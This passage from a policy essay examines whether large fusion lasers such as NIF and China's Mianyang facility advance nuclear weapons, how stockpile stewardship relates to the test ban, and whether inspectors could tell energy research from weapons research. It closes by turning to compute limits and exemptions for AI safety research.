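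More secrecy may not solve the problem. The National Research Council panel warned that denying countries information or technology could push some of them to start covert programmes or leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). European governments instead tried to keep fusion energy research separate from weapons work. An official told the panel in 2010 that Europe's fusion energy programmes did not use weapons codes or check their own codes against them, and that indirect drive was unpopular in these programmes because of its sensitivity. France kept indirect drive for defence work at Laser Mégajoule and did not intend to use it for energy.

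So far, there is little sign that fusion lasers have helped any country build its first nuclear weapon. India, Pakistan and North Korea developed their weapons through explosive tests, without a laser close to NIF's size. Germany and Japan have studied laser fusion for decades and have no nuclear weapons. The countries that have built or planned the largest lasers, including Russia and China, already had hydrogen bombs. Useful physics could still be spreading slowly, which would be hard to detect from outside, but this history suggests that a megajoule laser is more likely to improve an existing arsenal than to create a new one.

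### Plutonium, tritium and inspectors

Fusion machines also produce neutrons, which can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. At NIF the quantities are trivial. Its record shot released about $3\times10^{18}$ neutrons. If every one of them made an atom of plutonium, the total would be

$$3\times10^{18}\times\frac{239\ \text{g}}{6.02\times10^{23}}\approx1.2\ \text{mg}.$$

A year of such shots, at NIF's average of 337, would make about 0.4 grams. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb.

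A power plant firing several times a second would release far more neutrons than today's research facilities. To make plutonium with them secretly, its owners would have to bring in large amounts of uranium, which the plant would not normally handle, and build a separate facility to extract the plutonium. The National Research Council panel thought that inspectors would probably notice both, and that a fission reactor would be a simpler source. It concluded that fusion plants raise fewer concerns about weapons materials than fission plants do. It made exceptions for uninspected plants, which could increase the risk in a region with no other nuclear facilities, and for fusion-fission hybrids, which would combine the disadvantages of both technologies.

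Tritium is harder to control. A fusion plant producing one gigawatt of heat would make about 60 kilograms a year, or roughly 7 grams an hour. The panel thought a few grams could matter to a country that already had nuclear weapons. An hour's production would therefore be worth diverting, and inspectors would find so small a loss hard to detect. But nobody can make a nuclear weapon from tritium alone with current technology, and the simplest fission bombs do not need it. A large diversion would mainly be a warning that a country was working on more advanced weapons.

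The panel proposed bringing fusion plants under the IAEA's existing inspections or a similar system. It had not seen a credible, complete design for an inertial fusion plant, so it saw a chance to make plants easy to inspect from the start. It also wanted countries to discuss the problem early, and cited an article by Goldston and Glaser that called for "direct and transparent review" of the risks.

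These safeguards would work best for fusion power plants, which do not exist yet, and much less well for research facilities, which concerned the panel more. A laboratory that mixes science with defence work is harder to open to international inspectors than a commercial plant, and the NPT does not require the five recognized nuclear powers to accept inspections.

### The fear of a pure fusion bomb

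Every hydrogen bomb built so far needs a fission bomb to set it off. In July 1998, Makhijani and Zerriffi, two critics of NIF at the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, argued in *Dangerous Thermonuclear Quest* that laboratory ignition could lead to pure fusion weapons, which would have no fission stage.

A pure fusion weapon would have no minimum size, because fusion fuel needs no critical mass. It would also produce no fission fallout. Makhijani and Zerriffi feared that governments would therefore be more willing to use small ones on a battlefield. They estimated that neutrons from a one-ton fusion explosion would kill people over about a hundred times the lethal area of a conventional bomb with the same blast. Existing controls would do little to stop such weapons from spreading, since they mostly restrict access to plutonium and enriched uranium, which a pure fusion weapon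 would not need.

Makhijani and Zerriffi accepted that no one had shown a pure fusion weapon to be feasible. Someone would first have to ignite fusion fuel without a fission bomb, and then find an energy source small and light enough to carry. They expected ignition to make further development hard to stop. Political pressure for the weapons would grow, and in some respects a weapon would be easier to make than a power station, presumably because it has to work only once. They wanted governments to stop building NIF and Laser Mégajoule, renounce pure fusion weapons and adopt Garwin's limit of $10^{14}$ neutrons a shot. NIF's record shot produced about 30,000 times that many.

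The usual reply is that the machines, which fill buildings, are too large to be weapons. Spaulding (2022), in *What Does a Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough Mean for Energy Production*, compares NIF to three football fields. Two critics, Zerriffi and Makhijani (1999), had already agreed in *Pure Fusion Weapons?* that nobody could shrink NIF's lasers into a weapon. They were concerned that scientists would use NIF to learn how to design good targets, and then drive similar targets with more compact energy sources.

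The National Research Council panel did not consider a laser fusion weapon a credible, immediate concern, although it thought advances in laser technology might change this in the distant future. In 1998 the Department of Energy stated that the United States had no pure fusion weapon, was not developing one, and had found no credible design. According to the panel, the Soviet Union had a similar experience. Governments have reasons not to be fully frank about such work. But both countries had excellent weapons designers and an interest in the result, so their apparent failure is fairly good evidence that the problem is hard.

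Ignition in 2021 and 2022 removed the first of the critics' two obstacles to a pure fusion weapon, at least for a laser in a building. It also showed how hard the second obstacle, making the device portable, would be to overcome. NIF needed about 2 MJ of laser light and at least 300 MJ of electricity, and researchers who want higher yields are planning bigger machines. The approaches that might one day be portable have not come close to ignition, and no government has announced a pure fusion weapons programme. Such weapons remain a real possibility, but the 2022 result did little to bring them nearer. A ban on combining tritium with high explosives, which the critics also supported, would guard against the most likely route without affecting NIF.

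### The case against stewardship

The charge that these machines feed an arms race concerns stockpile stewardship as a whole, of which NIF is the most visible part. Prager, a plasma physicist at Princeton, and Córdova Carrizales, a doctoral student at MIT, made the case in Physics Today in April 2026. They argue that the test ban was meant to slow the improvement of nuclear weapons by limiting what countries could learn from explosions, but that American scientists now learn more from laboratory experiments and simulations than they ever did from tests. They call the programme a "work-around" that violates the treaty's intent.

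They think other countries respond to this. A country with neither tests nor a stewardship programme may try to catch up, and a rival with its own programme may fear that the United States is designing new weapons. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, warned in 1994 that other countries might see stewardship as an attempt to keep developing more sophisticated weapons.

Changes in the official description of the programme support this concern. In 1994 the Department of Energy's strategy stated that no one was designing new weapons. By 2018 the Pentagon's review of nuclear policy had rejected a permanent policy of "no new nuclear capabilities", and the 2025 stewardship plan included defining warheads suited to future threats. Annual funding for the programme's research and technology rose from $2 billion in 2019 to a requested $4.2 billion for 2026.

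The laboratories typically aim for 90 percent confidence that a warhead's yield will be within 10 percent of the specified figure. Prager and Córdova Carrizales also question whether a country needs that much reliability. They argue that no enemy would attack a country with thousands of warheads in the hope that some would explode with slightly too little force. They would prefer a smaller programme that kept the weapons safe and secure, with no tests and less research. They think a return to testing would probably be worse than the present arrangement.

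Their point about reliability is persuasive about deterrence, since an enemy might never doubt the weapons, but it is less convincing as a forecast of what an American government would do. A president or laboratory director who had lost confidence in a warhead could still demand a test, and Clinton reserved the right to withdraw from the treaty in that situation.

The new American and French warheads are better evidence for their case because they show that laboratory work has done more than preserve old weapons. But designers have stayed close to designs that past tests support, as France did with its robust design, so the test ban still seems to restrain radical changes.

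### India's refusal and the duty to disarm

India made a similar complaint during the treaty negotiations. In 1995 it had tried to ban contained fusion explosions. On 20 June 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference on Disarmament that India "cannot accept any restraints on its capability" while other countries refused to commit to eliminating their weapons. India never signed the treaty, and in May 1998 it tested nuclear weapons.

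Zerriffi and Makhijani attribute both decisions partly to stewardship. They say India wanted a treaty that would promote disarmament as well as prevent the spread of weapons, and concluded that the final version would not promote disarmament. After its tests, India announced its own stewardship programme. The announcement supports the critics' view that other countries copy such programmes, but India presented its programme as part of a plan to give up testing, as defenders of stewardship would expect.

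Stewardship was probably not India's main reason. Ghose objected to other countries keeping nuclear weapons at all. India had refused to join the NPT since 1968 because the treaty divides the world into countries that may have these weapons and countries that may not. India also exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, two decades before stewardship began. NIF and the programme around it gave India a good argument for a position it already held.

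Article VI of the NPT commits its members to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the nuclear arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. In 1995 the nuclear powers persuaded the other members to extend the treaty indefinitely. According to Makhijani and Zerriffi, the test ban was the only explicit step towards disarmament that the nuclear powers offered in return, and stewardship then undermined it by preserving their arsenals for the indefinite future. Prager and Córdova Carrizales point out that the official plan requires the programme to be able to service the stockpile for 50 years or more.

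Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention laboratories or set a date for disarmament. A government can maintain its warheads while negotiating to have fewer of them, as the United States and Russia did for years after the Cold War. But a 50-year plan to maintain warheads is hard to reconcile with a serious intention to disarm, and maintenance was easier to defend while the two countries still had a treaty limiting their arsenals.

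### What stewardship bought

Defenders of stewardship reply that the United States would not have accepted a test ban without it. Clinton relied on the laboratory directors' assurances when he committed the country to a zero-yield treaty, and he made stewardship the first of six safeguards on which American participation would depend. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* describes an earlier presidential directive that set the policy for stewardship, to sustain the stockpile through the moratorium or an eventual test ban.

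This secured the laboratories' cooperation, but the Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999. Prager and Córdova Carrizales attribute the rejection to partisan politics, uncertainty about detecting foreign tests, and doubts about whether stewardship could replace American tests. The doubts about stewardship were understandable at the time, because NIF was years from completion and its cost estimate had just proved unreliable. The United States therefore paid for the programme without ratifying the treaty, although it has kept to the moratorium.

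The defenders also argue that working laboratories remove a reason to test. Days after ignition was announced in December 2022, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called NIF's success "a valuable retort" to calls for new explosions. *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* (Spaulding, 2026) explains that a test would now add little, because an advanced nuclear power needs to know whether a warhead's yield might differ slightly from the design, rather than whether it will explode. This requires detailed measurements of ageing materials, which scientists can make more easily in a laboratory than in an underground explosion.

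Spaulding, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, had described NIF in 2022 as part of "a new technological arms race". He wrote that nuclear powers now show that their deterrent is credible by demonstrating their skill in high-energy physics. The two statements are compatible, because competition between laboratories is less dangerous than competition in nuclear explosions, even if it may be wasteful and may produce better warheads.

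The length of the testing halt is consistent with this view. On 14 January 2026 it became the longest period without a known nuclear explosion since 1945, and by December it had lasted more than nine years. Only North Korea has openly tested this century. But stewardship is only part of the explanation. Most governments now treat testing as taboo, and the American public opposes it. The United States also has a technical lead to protect. It has records from 1,030 tests, compared with 715 for Russia and 45 for China, so it would gain the least if every country resumed testing.

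### Two readings of China's machines

In their 2026 report for the Hudson Institute, Creedon and colleagues argue that the United States should build more of these facilities because China is doing so. They say China has invested about $10 billion in inertial fusion projects and is building or planning five large facilities. One is a laser at least 50 percent larger than NIF. Another, Julong-2, is a pulsed-power machine designed for 50 million amperes, nearly twice what Sandia's Z can deliver. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which is behind much of this work, also designs China's nuclear weapons.

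Creedon and colleagues fear that the machines will help China design smaller and more powerful warheads, protect its missiles against radiation and defeat American missile defences. They want NNSA to work with private fusion companies as NASA did when it helped companies develop cargo spacecraft. NNSA would set requirements, pay companies for reaching milestones and buy experimental shots. They note that Congress has provided up to $10 million for such partnerships, and that both chambers have added language to the 2027 defence bill to allow commercial agreements for nuclear effects testing.

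Critics of stewardship can accept most of these facts and draw the opposite conclusion. Prager and Córdova Carrizales cite China's new laser as a sign that the American programme may be contributing to an arms race. The United States built NIF to maintain its weapons without nuclear tests, China is building something larger, and American experts now want a larger machine in response. Creedon and colleagues take the same events as evidence that China is pursuing an advantage and that American restraint would only help it.

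Neither side can show why China is building these machines. China might well want them even if NIF had never existed, because its designers have far fewer test records than the Americans and so more to gain from a good laboratory. The figures also need some caution, because Creedon and colleagues take nearly all of them from one January 2026 article by the analyst Jimmy Goodrich. They also say that the United States has no comparable facility under construction. That is true of government projects, but it leaves out Pacific Fusion, whose planned machine would carry more current than Julong-2.

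Still, the Hudson report is itself some evidence of how an arms race could work. It warns of danger in Chinese experiments that would resemble Livermore's. In October 2025, NIF irradiated plutonium to help assess whether American warheads could get through missile defences, one of the purposes the report worries about in China's case. Chinese officials who read Livermore's announcement could reasonably see the same danger in the American experiments. Each country may believe it is only keeping up, and both will end up with more capable weapons laboratories.

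The proposed partnerships would also make it harder to stop weapons knowledge from spreading. Creedon and colleagues acknowledge that some of the most valuable simulation tools and target designs are secret, and they want rules on security clearances, exports and foreign ownership. Such rules might work, but they would bring commercial fusion closer to weapons science, whereas the European programmes tried to keep the two apart.

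### Arsenals without limits and talk of new tests

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian deployed nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. In *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, Kroenig and Marine (2026) say its expiry left nuclear arsenals without enforceable limits for the first time since the 1970s. They blame the collapse of agreements between Washington and Moscow, growing great-power rivalry and the rise of China, which may have 1,500 warheads by 2035.

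Stewardship looks like at most a secondary cause of an arms race. It began while the United States and Russia were cutting their arsenals, continued through years of further cuts, and is still running now that the cuts have stopped, so it cannot by itself explain the change. It can make a build-up easier once governments want one, because they can develop warheads without the political damage of testing them.

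Recent disputes over nuclear testing pose a harder problem for the facilities' defenders. On 30 October 2025 President Trump threatened to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the president meant experiments without a nuclear explosion, but the Arms Control Association noted that the White House had not confirmed this. In February 2026 a senior US official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Later that month, according to AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026), another official, Christopher Yeaw, indicated the United States was ready to conduct low-yield tests itself.

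US officials estimate the alleged Chinese explosion at ten tons of TNT. That would be nearly 5,000 times the energy of NIF's record shot, yet small enough to be hard to identify from a distance. China denies the allegation, and Russia denies similar ones. Kimball reports in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right*, a May 2026 analysis for the Arms Control Association, that the available seismic data are inconclusive. Schneider (2026) defends the president's order in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* and notes that American committees and commissions have reported suspicions of Chinese or Russian tests since 1999. These suspicions and the inconclusive seismic data neither confirm nor rule out a Chinese test.

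Officials responsible for the weapons have not asked for explosive tests. Kimball reports that NNSA and US Strategic Command both reaffirmed that there was no technical or military basis to resume them. Jill Hruby, a former head of NNSA, says low-yield tests would provide some extra information but are unnecessary for stewardship, according to AFSA's *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*. In May 2026 Wright said that the country did not need explosive testing, though he and NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, acknowledged that the president could still choose it (Salem (2026), in *Wright*).

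Defenders of stewardship would have predicted roughly this, but it also shows the limits of their argument. Laboratories can remove the technical reason for a test, but a president may want one to match a rival or send a message. Kimball reports that in an internal document from February, NNSA planned to carry out the president's testing directive before the end of 2028 but did not make clear what kind of test that meant. In August, Yeaw was still arguing that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume explosions (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*).

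President Putin promised "reciprocal measures" and reportedly asked for options for Russian tests. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported in September that 179 countries had ratified the test ban, while Russian officials blamed the United States for the treaty not being in force. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) put the risk of a return to testing at its highest in decades. If one country resumed testing, it would become very hard to achieve what the critics want, which is no testing and little stewardship.

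As of 9 October 2026, the Arms Control Association judged that no country was openly violating the test ban, and the United States had not carried out its threat. NNSA had just set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA (2026)). According to Atwood and Winkie (2026), the Trump administration was also pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Hruby had proposed similar visits in 2023, in which American, Russian and Chinese observers would take radiation detectors to each other's underground experiments. Until the test ban enters into force and allows inspections at short notice, such visits will depend on the host's consent.

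## Can an outsider tell energy research from weapons research?

Governments could agree to limit weapons work at fusion facilities only if each could check what the others were doing. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) propose that whether such checks are possible depends on two properties of a technology, which they call distinguishability and integration.

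Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by what the technology looks like, how countries develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they could convert a civilian version into a military one. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship by its big guns and heavy armour, but a uranium enrichment plant looks much the same whether it supplies reactors or bombs.

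Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much monitoring would expose. An inspector who visits a drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones may also learn the weak points of other military drones, see unrelated equipment nearby and learn trade secrets.

When the two uses are hard to tell apart, governments can usually let inspectors in, provided the inspectors won't learn much else. If inspections would expose too much, they can usually rely on satellites and spies instead, as long as the military version is easy to recognize. The hardest case combines low distinguishability with high integration, because an agreement then needs close inspection, which gives away too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone".

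### Missiles, satellites and reactors

The study tested the theory on every technology that countries have used as a weapon or weapon platform since the industrial revolution. It counted 24 such technologies, which gave 29 cases because some changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships. Agreements relied on intelligence or restricted inspections. |
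| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including the production of nuclear material. Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Agreements almost always failed. |

Soviet missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart between 1964 and the early 1970s. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans wanted inspections to distinguish them, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles.

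Satellites were the opposite case. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the late 1970s armies and businesses both depended on satellites. When the American and Soviet governments tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The talks stalled, yet the same governments signed another treaty on missiles in June 1979. This is some of the best evidence for the theory, because poor relations between the two countries cannot easily explain why one negotiation failed while the other succeeded.

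Nuclear material is hard to monitor from a distance because the same plants can supply reactors and bombs. But inspecting a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so governments could accept IAEA inspectors. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

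The evidence is limited because Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves, and only five fall in the dead zone. One of those, biotechnology, did produce the Biological Weapons Convention, though compliance is very hard to verify. Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that are not weapons in themselves, such as engines and factory equipment. Including these technologies would have made the theory look stronger than it is, because governments had little reason to limit them anyway. A research laser is not a weapon either, so applying the theory to one is an extrapolation.

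A close precedent may be the Allied inspection of German factories after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles restricted arms production, and the inspectors had to separate machinery for making weapons from ordinary machinery in a country with 7,000 factories. Many machines could do both jobs, and one company, Rheinmetall, made artillery under the guise of railway work. The inspectors struggled to tell the two apart even though they had far more access than any government is likely to grant at a weapons laboratory today.

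Large fusion lasers are hard to classify. They are rare, expensive and have few uses, so by Vaynman and Volpe's definition they have low integration, like nuclear material, which should make inspections tolerable. But the largest ones are in or near weapons laboratories and share staff with them, so an inspector could learn a good deal about warheads. A laser of the same design on an ordinary industrial estate would be much easier to open to inspectors.

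### What analysts saw at Mianyang

The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, is based in Mianyang, a city in Sichuan province. In November 2020 Marshall Billingslea, the US envoy for arms control, released satellite images of what he described as China's build-up of nuclear weapons facilities. One showed a cleared plot at Mianyang.

By January 2025 a huge X-shaped building stood on the plot. Feast and Doyle, in *Satellite images show China building huge secret fusion research facility, analysts say*, reported that Decker Eveleth, a researcher at the CNA Corporation, had identified a central bay for a target chamber and four arms that would house laser bays. The layout resembled NIF's, though Eveleth estimated that the experiment bay was about 50 percent bigger. He had also obtained construction documents that named the site the "Laser Fusion Major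 Device Laboratory". Paddison, in *China is building a giant laser*, reported that contract documents also used the term "laser fusion".

The building's shape and the documents together make a good case that this is a fusion laser. They are much weaker evidence of how powerful it will be. Omar Hurricane, chief scientist of Livermore's fusion programme, told Feast and Doyle that it is probably now possible to match or exceed NIF's energy in a smaller building. By the same logic, a bigger building need not hold a more energetic laser. Eveleth's estimate has also become less precise as others have repeated it. Eveleth measured the size of one bay, but Goodrich (2026), in *China’s Hidden Quest to Win in Pulsed Power Fusion*, describes the whole facility as at least 50 percent larger than NIF, and Creedon and colleagues repeat that figure from Goodrich.

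Analysts disagreed more about the laser's purpose. William Alberque of the Stimson Center thought that any country with such a laser would probably use it to improve its weapons. Eveleth said the laser could be a reassuring sign that China does not plan explosive tests, or it could help China develop more sophisticated warheads, including smaller ones. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, doubted that the laser would "make an enormous difference", because China has few test records to compare with its laser experiments. However, China also has more to learn because it has few records.

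Some experts told Paddison that the site might be a hybrid of fusion and fission. China has plans for a hybrid power reactor, but Goodrich describes that as a separate project driven by electrical pulses.

A satellite image from 24 November 2025, which Goodrich published in January 2026, shows the laser building still under construction. Goodrich says experts expect the laser to be called Shenguang-IV. In February 2026, *Deep in China's Mountains, a Nuclear Revival Takes Shape*, a New York Times report, described the facility as part of China's nuclear weapons build-up and said scientists could use it to study warheads without detonating them. None of these accounts reports that the laser has fired.

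A simple formula explains why the images did not settle the argument. Let $W$ mean that a country built a facility mainly for weapons, $C$ that it built it mainly for energy, and $E$ whatever the analyst observes. Then

$$\frac{P(W\mid E)}{P(C\mid E)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(C)}\times\frac{P(E\mid W)}{P(E\mid C)}.$$

The last fraction compares how likely the observation would be under each explanation. A country needs laser bays and a target chamber for either purpose, so the fraction is close to one and the analyst's opinion should hardly change.

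Other buildings in China are much more informative. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes dome-shaped chambers for testing high explosives and a tube about 600 metres long for simulating blasts, which the imagery analyst Renny Babiarz identified at another part of the weapons complex. nuclear-news' *Revealed* (2026), a summary of a Telegraph investigation, also mentions a tube of that length and says experts believe it is used to test whether nuclear weapons would withstand an attack. Such a tube has no obvious use in fusion energy research.

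The best public evidence about the Mianyang laser's purpose comes from the academy that owns it. Goodrich reports that scientists there have said their high-energy-density research will concentrate on "serving strategic defense applications" in the near and medium term, as well as on civilian fusion energy. The academy is also recruiting 2,000 people for its inertial fusion programmes. So the laser very probably has both a military purpose and an energy purpose, much like NIF.

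### Signs that could separate the two uses

Someone with more access than satellite images provide could look for the seven more specific signs in the table, which would apply at any large fusion laser.

| Sign | Visible from outside? | What access could reveal | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target contents | No | Whether a shot includes weapons materials | Target designs and material data |
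| Diagnostics | Rarely, through purchasing records | What the researchers want to measure | Gaps in their knowledge of weapons |
| Classified shots | No | How many there are, if the host admits it | The purpose and results of the shots |
| Fissile material | Sometimes, through guarded stores and transport | Whether plutonium or uranium is present | The composition of weapons metal |
| Staffing | Partly, through job advertisements and papers | Who works on both weapons and energy | The identities and skills of weapons scientists |
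| Funding | Yes in the United States, much less in China | Which programme pays for a shot | Priorities of the weapons programme |
| Publication | Yes | Which results stay unpublished | Few, unless the host has to explain the gaps |

Staffing, funding and publication are the easiest things to check from outside, but they mostly describe the institution as a whole. To learn about a particular shot, an analyst needs to see the target and the instruments, which are inside the building and, as Creedon and colleagues note, sometimes classified.

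Plutonium would be the clearest sign of weapons work, but small samples are hard to detect. About 6 percent of weapons-grade plutonium is the isotope plutonium-240, which gives off roughly a thousand neutrons per gram each second. A five-gram sample would therefore emit about 300 neutrons a second. One metre away, the number crossing each square centimetre per second would be

$$\frac{300}{4\pi(100\ \text{cm})^2}\approx0.002,$$

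which is less than the natural background from cosmic rays. An inspector would have to bring a detector very close to the sample. A good gamma-ray detector would work better, but it could also reveal the metal's composition, which the host may want to keep secret. Plutonium would also be weaker evidence at a hybrid reactor, whose designers might have civilian reasons to handle fissile material.

An outsider cannot rely on publication alone to tell energy research from weapons research. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *SG-II-U High Power Laser Facility* (2025) reports that another Chinese fusion laser has 16 beams and an energy of about 10 kilojoules. This makes the silence about Mianyang look suspicious, but laboratories often say little about unfinished machines, and companies keep secrets for commercial reasons. Publishing does not rule out weapons work either. *Research progress of laboratory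 astrophysics based on large laser facilities in China* (2026) lists Shenguang-III, which the weapons academy already runs at Mianyang, among the lasers that Chinese scientists use to study astrophysics.

Energy research should become easier to recognize as it gets closer to building a power station. A fusion power station needs turbines, cooling equipment, a connection to the grid and a factory that makes hundreds of thousands of targets a day. Weapons scientists have little use for any of these, and most of them are visible from space. Civilian and military fusion research may therefore diverge, as civilian and military rockets did when each was improved for its own purpose. But a research laser that fires once a day needs none of this equipment, so the absence of such equipment at Mianyang is not evidence against an interest in energy.

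### How NIF would look to a stranger

From above, NIF is a large building at a nuclear weapons laboratory. Its money comes from the weapons budget, many of its scientists work for the weapons programme, and some of its experiments are classified. From these signs alone, an outsider would call it a weapons facility. That is right about who pays for NIF and why, but it doesn't indicate what the laser is doing on a given day.

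Livermore divides the laser's time among several programmes. Ignition experiments and weapons physics take most of it, and NNSA pays for both. Smaller shares go to survivability tests and to Discovery Science, a programme through which academic scientists compete for time. NIF averages 337 shots a year, so even a tenth of them would be only about 34.

Energy researchers have no comparable block of shots. They learn mainly from the ignition shots, which the weapons programme pays for. Sorting shots by programme shows who asked for them, but it puts the largest area of interest to energy researchers under a weapons heading. An inspector who counted every NNSA shot as weapons research would miss nearly all of NIF's contribution to energy. Counting every ignition shot as energy research would instead leave out much of what the weapons programme gets from the laser.

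### One shot, two purposes

An outsider with full access to the building could tell what some experiments were for. Anyone who saw the plutonium samples in NIF's October 2025 shot would have known they were there for weapons research. But data on the performance of the capsule that supplied the neutrons is as useful for designing power plant targets as data from any other ignition shot.

The December 2022 shot also served both purposes. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Livermore, quotes the Department of Energy as saying it would "provide unprecedented capability" for stockpile stewardship and offer "valuable insights into the prospects of clean fusion energy". Both statements were true, and the shot also carried a sample holder for weapons work. An inspector could have watched the whole experiment and read every measurement without finding a reason to prefer one description to the other.

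Experiments without fusion can be just as ambiguous. Measuring how iron absorbs X-rays helps scientists understand the Sun, and it can also test the opacity calculations in a weapons code. The sample material sometimes reveals the purpose of an experiment, but iron and copper usually don't.

The main difficulty is that an experiment's purpose often depends on how people later use the data. A physicist can use a measurement to correct a fusion code, and a colleague can use it in a weapons code. If the results are public, a weapons designer in another country can use them years later without the original team knowing. To follow the data, inspectors would need access to the weapons codes, which no nuclear power would allow.

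A laboratory that spends most of its shots on heavy metals and radiation damage is probably interested in weapons, even if no single shot proves it. With a complete list of targets over several years, an analyst could probably estimate the balance between materials research and fusion. But ignition experiments, which matter most for energy, would stay ambiguous however many the analyst counted.

### What openness could add

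Letting outsiders use the machine is the easiest remedy for a host to accept. France gives academics a quarter of the experimental time at Laser Mégajoule, and the private company Pacific Fusion has run experiments at Sandia's Z machine, according to the American Nuclear Society. Visitors who use a machine learn how much energy it delivers and how well it works, so a government would find it hard to mislead the world about the machine's basic abilities. But visitors see only their own experiments, so foreign scientists who ran planetary science experiments at Mianyang would not learn what others did there the following week.

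Published yields would also make it harder to exaggerate or hide what a machine can do. Rivals could check them with simple equipment. NIF already uses zirconium foils to count neutrons, and an inspector could bring a foil to the wall of the target chamber, five metres from the target. On a shot equal to NIF's record of 8.6 MJ, the number of neutrons crossing each square centimetre of the foil would be about

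$$\frac{3\times10^{18}}{4\pi(500\ \text{cm})^2}\approx10^{12}.$$

That is plenty to measure, and the foil would reveal little about the target's design. Governments could use such a check to enforce a limit on yields if they ever wanted one, but it could not show what the neutrons were for.

Visits can be made less intrusive. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could look, and a laser laboratory could similarly cover its instruments and show visitors only the target chamber. Engineers have also designed detectors for warhead inspections that measure a sample but display only a yes or no. Such a detector could confirm that a target held no plutonium without revealing anything else about it. The host and the visitors would both have to trust the detector, which is difficult when each suspects the other of tampering.

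A declared shot plan would go further. Each year the host would publish a list of experiments with their general purpose, materials and expected yield, and inspectors would check a few at random. Suppose a laser fires 337 times a year, the host misdescribes 10 of the shots, and inspectors attend 20. Their chance of attending at least one false shot is roughly

$$1-\left(1-\frac{10}{337}\right)^{20}\approx0.45.$$

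A host that cheated would have a nearly even chance of being caught in the first year, and its odds would worsen every year after that. But inspectors could catch only lies they could recognize, such as an undeclared plutonium sample. They could not prevent the data from an honestly declared ignition shot from being used in a weapons code. The host would also want to exempt its classified shots from inspection, and if it could classify as many as it liked, it could exempt all its sensitive work.

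These measures would best support a rule about something physical, such as a ban on fissile samples or a limit on yield. A rule that allowed energy research but forbade weapons research would be nearly unenforceable at an ignition laser. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a related approach for technologies in the dead zone, with governments trying to restrict behaviour instead of capabilities. The nuclear test ban already works somewhat like this, since it forbids explosions but lets countries own the laboratories.

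At NIF and Mianyang, however, the main obstacle to such rules is not secrecy but the fact that neither government has promised to keep weapons research out of its laser, so inspectors would have nothing to verify. The United States says openly that it uses NIF for weapons research, and China's weapons scientists have been fairly open about their aims too. A ban on fissile samples would also have stopped a test the United States wanted, the plutonium test that supported the W87-1 warhead.

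Telling the two uses apart matters more in countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, such as Germany and Japan, because others want to check that they keep that promise. A fusion plant there would have no warhead secrets to protect, so inspectors could examine its targets and materials much as they already examine reactors. They still could not tell what its engineers might one day do with their knowledge of ignition, though that knowledge alone would not give the country a bomb.

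## What does the case suggest for AI safety research that needs frontier-scale computing?

Governments may soon have to decide whether agreements on artificial intelligence should exempt research. In summer 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the United States to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Several proposals would limit training, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Others would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into building better models.

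Supporters of such limits also want more research on making AI safe, so an agreement might exempt that research, much as the test ban left room for NIF. But some safety research may need the same chips and the same kind of model as the restricted work, and a company could present almost any large experiment as a safety study.

### Which questions need a large model

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. If an H100, a widely used AI chip, performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second during training, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would need about 29,000 of them for 100 days.

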